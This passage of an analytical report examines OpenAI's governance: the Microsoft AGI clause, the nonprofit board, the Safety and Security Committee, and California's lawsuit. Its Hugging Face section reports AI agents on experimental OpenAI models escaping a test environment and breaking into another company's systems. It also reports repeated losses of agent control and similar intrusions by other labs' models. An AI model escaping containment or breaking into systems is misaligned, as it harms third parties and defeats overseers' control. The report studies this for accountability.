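| Exclusive rights | None over AGI | End | Ended in April 2026 |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Probably none from AGI | Ends | Through 2030, up to the cap |
| Rights to research methods | Probably none for AGI | End | Unclear |

If OpenAI's board had declared in mid-2024 that its newest model was AGI, Microsoft would have lost that model and, by GeekWire's account, future models too. Willison says that all of Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would be void after AGI, but OpenAI's description excluded only the AGI system, which suggests that Microsoft would have kept the older models. Microsoft would almost certainly have contested the declaration. The board would have had to argue that the model could generate about $100 billion in profit, when OpenAI's revenue in 2023 was $2 billion.

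The December 2025 case is close to what happened. Late that year Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people had not really noticed. This was not a formal declaration under the contract, but if OpenAI had made one and the panel had agreed, Microsoft would have kept the model and lost its share of OpenAI's revenue, about a fifth. OpenAI took in more than $20 billion in 2025, so that share was worth at least $4 billion a year. The declaration would also have benefited Microsoft by ending the limits on how much computing power it could use to build its own AGI with OpenAI's technology.

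If AGI were declared in December 2026, Microsoft would lose at most its access to research methods. As a large shareholder, it would probably gain more than it lost.

### Board, panel or nobody

The argument for letting the nonprofit's board decide is that it had a duty to the mission and could learn more about an unreleased system than any outsider. But it also had commercial reasons to declare AGI too early or too late. Declaring AGI would have freed OpenAI from its largest partner, which is why several reports treat the clause as a bargaining chip. Delaying would have kept that partner's money and computers coming. A board is a poor judge when its own organization stands to gain or lose billions of dollars from the ruling, even if every director is honest.

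An expert panel would have been more neutral, at least if neither company controlled it. But the companies never published its members, how they would choose them, or the criteria the panel would apply. A panel with any independence would still have made a premature declaration harder, so The Decoder went a little too far in concluding that the parties with the most at stake were still deciding. The lack of published criteria is the stronger complaint. Reuters compares the clause to catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to pass on the risk of disasters. After a 2008 hurricane, vague terms led to a five-year legal fight over what one bond covered, and the industry moved toward triggers that anyone can check, such as wind speed at a particular place. The AGI clause is closer to the older bonds, because it would have relied on experts applying an unpublished definition.

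Dropping the determination helps because nobody can dispute a date or a dollar cap. It also fits OpenAI's view of AGI as a gradual development, whereas under the October contract a single announcement would have moved billions of dollars. The drawback is that nobody now has to assess formally, with money at stake, whether OpenAI has built AGI. That matters little for dividing revenue between two companies, and fixed dates are a better way to do that than a decision by a board or a panel.

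### Contract rights and control over deployment

The panel would have decided only what Microsoft was entitled to, not whether OpenAI could deploy a system. OpenAI could still have released a system that the panel verified as AGI, or released it under another description if the panel rejected the declaration. Losing the panel therefore did not deprive the public of a safeguard.

The older exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's license protected the nonprofit's freedom to keep AGI off the market. How well it did so depended on the test for AGI, and the $100 billion threshold had probably weakened that protection since 2023.

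OpenAI gave up most of that freedom in October 2025, when Microsoft's license expanded to include models built after AGI. Suppose the nonprofit objects to the company's plan to sell AGI to a handful of corporations and replaces its directors with people who refuse to sell it to anyone. Microsoft would still have its license and might be able to offer the system to its own customers. Keeping the system internal might not have kept it from Microsoft either, because the October terms gave Microsoft rights to research, including models intended only for internal use or research.

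The April amendment did little to change this. It let OpenAI license its technology to others, but Microsoft's exclusivity would have ended at AGI anyway, and its license still runs through 2032.

The companies have not explained what "appropriate safety guardrails" means. It could mean that Microsoft must respect a decision by the Safety and Security Committee to halt a model, or only that Microsoft must run its own safety tests. Neither reading would give the nonprofit an obvious way to stop Microsoft from selling a safe system on terms it considered bad for the public.

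## Whether the nonprofit's control works in practice

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The nonprofit's board has openly overruled the company's leadership once. On November 17, 2023, four of its six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, explaining only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within three days Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and most of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to quit unless the directors resigned. Investors wanted Altman back too, and staff were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. By November 22 Altman was set to return, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

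Legal control may give the nonprofit's board little power when funders and staff oppose it. OpenAI depended mostly on its researchers and on computers supplied by Microsoft, and a board cannot make researchers stay or Microsoft keep supplying computers. Former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives.

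Others think this particular board lost because it did not explain itself. The new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. According to the summary, the old board had fired Altman in a hurry, without a full inquiry or advance notice to key stakeholders, and had not expected to destabilize the company. The firing had been within the board's discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required it. OpenAI did not publish the full report.

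The old board had reasons it could have given. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and one of the four, testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo criticizing Altman. Toner said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. Employees who heard this on the first day might have been slower to side with him. But they would still have had shares to sell and an offer from Microsoft, so a better explanation might not have been enough.

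WilmerHale also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The crisis is therefore better evidence about the nonprofit's power to replace the company's leaders than about its power to stop a dangerous model, which the crisis did not test. Stopping a model would also require much less of employees than accepting a new chief executive. The nonprofit would need the power to replace leaders to stop the company from selling a safe AGI system in a way that harmed the public, but its only attempt to use that power failed.

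### Two boards with mostly the same members

When the restructuring closed, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. The restructuring agreements required a second such director within a year. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced the appointment of the second nonprofit-only director, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI.

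That left two of eleven directors serving only the nonprofit. *OpenAI Report Card* (October 2026) calls this the bare minimum. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition appears to have written the report, since it describes a May 2026 letter to Bonta as the work of the same group. The report calls Christiano's appointment both last-minute and six weeks early, and suggests it may have been a public relations move after the summer's security incident. Whatever the motive, Christiano has no seat on the company's board and no duty to its shareholders.

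The two directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board can raise objections but cannot win a vote on their own. If the board decides by simple majority, replacing the company's directors takes six votes, including at least four from people who sit on both boards. Their duties differ between the two roles, and the agreements require them to attend annual training on this. Not For Private Gain doubted in November 2025 that even conscientious directors acting in good faith could consistently keep the two roles apart.

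Directors who also sit on the company's board can keep the nonprofit informed about what the company is doing. The agreements preserve some of this advantage without sharing a director by letting Kolter attend the company's board meetings. A nonprofit with more directors like him and Christiano could be both well informed and independent.

Some directors also have outside business interests that involve OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted in its September review that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. Taylor, who chairs both boards, also runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras when OpenAI signed its $20 billion contract with the chipmaker, about two months after the restructuring agreements. These stakes show a conflict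 of interest, but they don't show that OpenAI got a bad deal.

The company must have a majority of independent directors, but its own board decides who counts as independent. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so it easily meets the requirement if only employees are excluded. It might not if important customers and business partners were excluded too.

### How the committee has used its power

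The best public evidence that the nonprofit's safety powers work is Kolter's testimony in Musk's trial on May 12, 2026. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had asked for more information before its final review many other times, which had also delayed a model, and that the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

The testimony is strong evidence that the committee does more than approve what the company has already decided. It is weaker evidence of what would happen in a serious conflict. In the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter did not identify the models, and OpenAI has not disclosed how long the delays lasted or what they cost. A company that accepts a short delay for more tests might still resist an order to withhold its best model for a year while competitors released theirs. The lack of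 pushback could mean that the company accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything very expensive.

At the same trial, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor indicated that it did not, and described the company as "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not think of the nonprofit as an overseer. An answer about research staff is limited evidence for that, but Taylor did assign safety to the company, even though he had defended the restructuring by saying that the nonprofit remained in charge.

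The nonprofit's hiring fits his description. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, almost five months after the restructuring, including people to lead its grants for AI resilience and the life sciences. As of September it had no chief executive, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone on its staff worked on overseeing the company. The committee's members are part-time directors. They can ask the company for help, but they would then be relying on the people they are supposed to check.

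### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had missed or misjudged warning signs for weeks, and they traced the attack to their own models only after Hugging Face disclosed it.

OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident. As of September, the company had not disclosed whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs or had any part in the decisions to continue testing. Either the company failed to tell its overseer about a serious safety problem, or the committee knew and did too little, or the company did not follow the committee's instructions.

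A power to halt releases would not have prevented the attack, because the company was still testing these models. The committee's authority also covers development, so it could in principle have required better containment or monitoring. But that requires detailed knowledge of experiments in progress, whereas a release gives the committee a set time to ask questions. If an AGI system is most dangerous before its release, the nonprofit's clearest power, halting releases, may come too late to prevent harm.

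OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, does not clarify the committee's role in testing. OpenAI last updated it in April 2025, before the restructuring, although the policy calls for a review at least once a year. It does not mention the committee's power to require safeguards. It was also supposed to set out safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI designated its Astra model as having critical cyber capabilities before setting out those safeguards, and was devising them as it went. OpenAI did pause some of Astra's training and testing, and announced in August that it would update the policy.

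In May 2026 OpenAI also published a narrower policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California and EU rules. Breaking it can lead to penalties under California law. But it applies mainly to models the company offers to outsiders, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models used internally. The legal penalties therefore apply to the policy that is less relevant to incidents like this one.

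In November the company announced a trial of what it calls embedded assessments. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) are to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. If their findings reach the committee, they could give it much better information than part-time directors can gather themselves.

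### California's lawsuit

If the nonprofit's directors fail to supervise the company, enforcement falls to the attorneys general. Not For Private Gain suggested in 2025 that the attorneys general's oversight might become more active in practice, even though the nonprofit they supervised had less power. The agreements gave them specific terms to enforce and required meetings with the company's senior executives at least quarterly and with a committee of the nonprofit's board twice a year.

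Bonta has since acted against OpenAI, though mostly outside the agreements. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that his office opened an investigation in September 2026 and then served a subpoena. On November 16 he sued both the nonprofit and the company in San Francisco. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about its controls. Bonta considers the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable".

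Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI had told his office it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. If he is right, the regular meetings have not given his office the information it needs.

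OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. It said the suit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Not For Private Gain partly supports this. It notes that models from Anthropic and Meta had also broken into other organizations' systems, but judges OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

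The lawsuit shows that a state can act against OpenAI, but it is weak evidence that nonprofit control protects the public. Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and could have brought similar claims against a developer not controlled by a nonprofit. Because he sued the nonprofit alongside the company, the nonprofit would be helping the state's case against itself if it publicly criticized the company's safety practices.

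### The money and the warrant

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) doubts that corporate structure makes much difference. Her report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, compares OpenAI with Google, an ordinary corporation, and Anthropic, a public benefit corporation with a separate long-term benefit trust. She argues that all three put their financial interests first when these conflict with their missions, because AI costs so much that they must keep attracting investors.

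The events of November 2023 fit her argument well. The delays Kolter described are evidence against it, but not strong evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much money the delays put at risk. All three companies also need enormous amounts of capital, so comparing them can show that structure has not overcome commercial pressure, but it can't show whether OpenAI would have behaved worse without the nonprofit.

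The nonprofit itself has a large financial stake in the company. At the end of 2025, it valued that stake at about $167 billion, consisting of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A 1 percent fall in the share price would have cut the value of its equity by about $1.4 billion, far more than its grants that year, which totaled about $41 million.

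The rights to further shares are probably the nonprofit's warrant, which requires the share price to rise tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain is right that the warrant rewards speed over caution, but it may overstate the effect on any one release. A tenfold rise in 15 years is about 17 percent a year. If the shares rose 20 percent a year, they would reach the target after about twelve and a half years, so delaying one model by six months would not by itself make the nonprofit lose the warrant. The nonprofit might lose it if a delay let a competitor take the market.

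The old profit caps created a similar incentive, because the nonprofit stood to gain most under them if the company became extraordinarily profitable. The warrant adds a deadline and a target share price, which could encourage risk-taking if the price were just short of the target near the deadline. Until then, the equity probably has more influence, because it loses value whenever bad news reaches investors.

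The nonprofit's shares in OpenAI can also encourage caution, since a disaster caused by an OpenAI model would lower their price. But harms that fall on other people, such as a concentration of economic power, would hurt investors much less. The directors do not personally receive the nonprofit's gains, and their duty is to the mission. They may still come to see a larger endowment as the best way to serve the mission, particularly if they think of the nonprofit as a grantmaker.

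### What outsiders can verify

Not For Private Gain's September review covered 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements. It rated five as compliant and eight as "presumed compliant", mostly because nothing public suggested a breach. It rated three as potentially noncompliant: the rule that safety decisions consider only the mission, the duty to give the nonprofit enough resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. It found that OpenAI had partly met its commitment to reduce risks to teenagers and others. The remaining three were uncertain or not yet due. One of these required a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano's appointment has since met it. The review found no definite breach, but outsiders had too little information to be sure about most of the commitments.

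The *OpenAI Report Card* is harsher, and some of its charges are weaker. It accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission during the restructuring, citing a change in the mission statement's wording, but the Charter has stated the mission without that word since 2018. It also says OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but OpenAI disbanded two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024. The loss of safety teams still matters to the nonprofit, because the committee depends on the company's staff for expertise.

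The company's annual public report on its progress toward the mission was supposed to make this kind of checking easier. The first was due around the end of October 2026, but the company does not appear to have published it by early December. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain how the committee learned of the summer's incidents and which releases it delayed. It also asks how the company would carry out the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI and assist it instead.

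### The planned stock market listing

OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner. The Class N rights should survive a listing unless the nonprofit's board gives them up, but nine of its eleven directors also sit on the board of the company that plans to list. Investors won't necessarily insist on removing such rights, since Anthropic registered for a public offering in 2026 with its trust in place.

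New shares would further dilute the nonprofit's votes against removing directors. But many small investors never vote, so the two-thirds of all shares needed to remove a director could be harder to reach in a public company than in one with a few large owners. The nonprofit's share of the vote might also shrink if OpenAI gives the federal government a stake. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies each give 5 percent, but has not said whether its own contribution would come from new shares or from existing ones, including the nonprofit's.

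The committee's approval right is harder to assess, because it comes from an unpublished contract.
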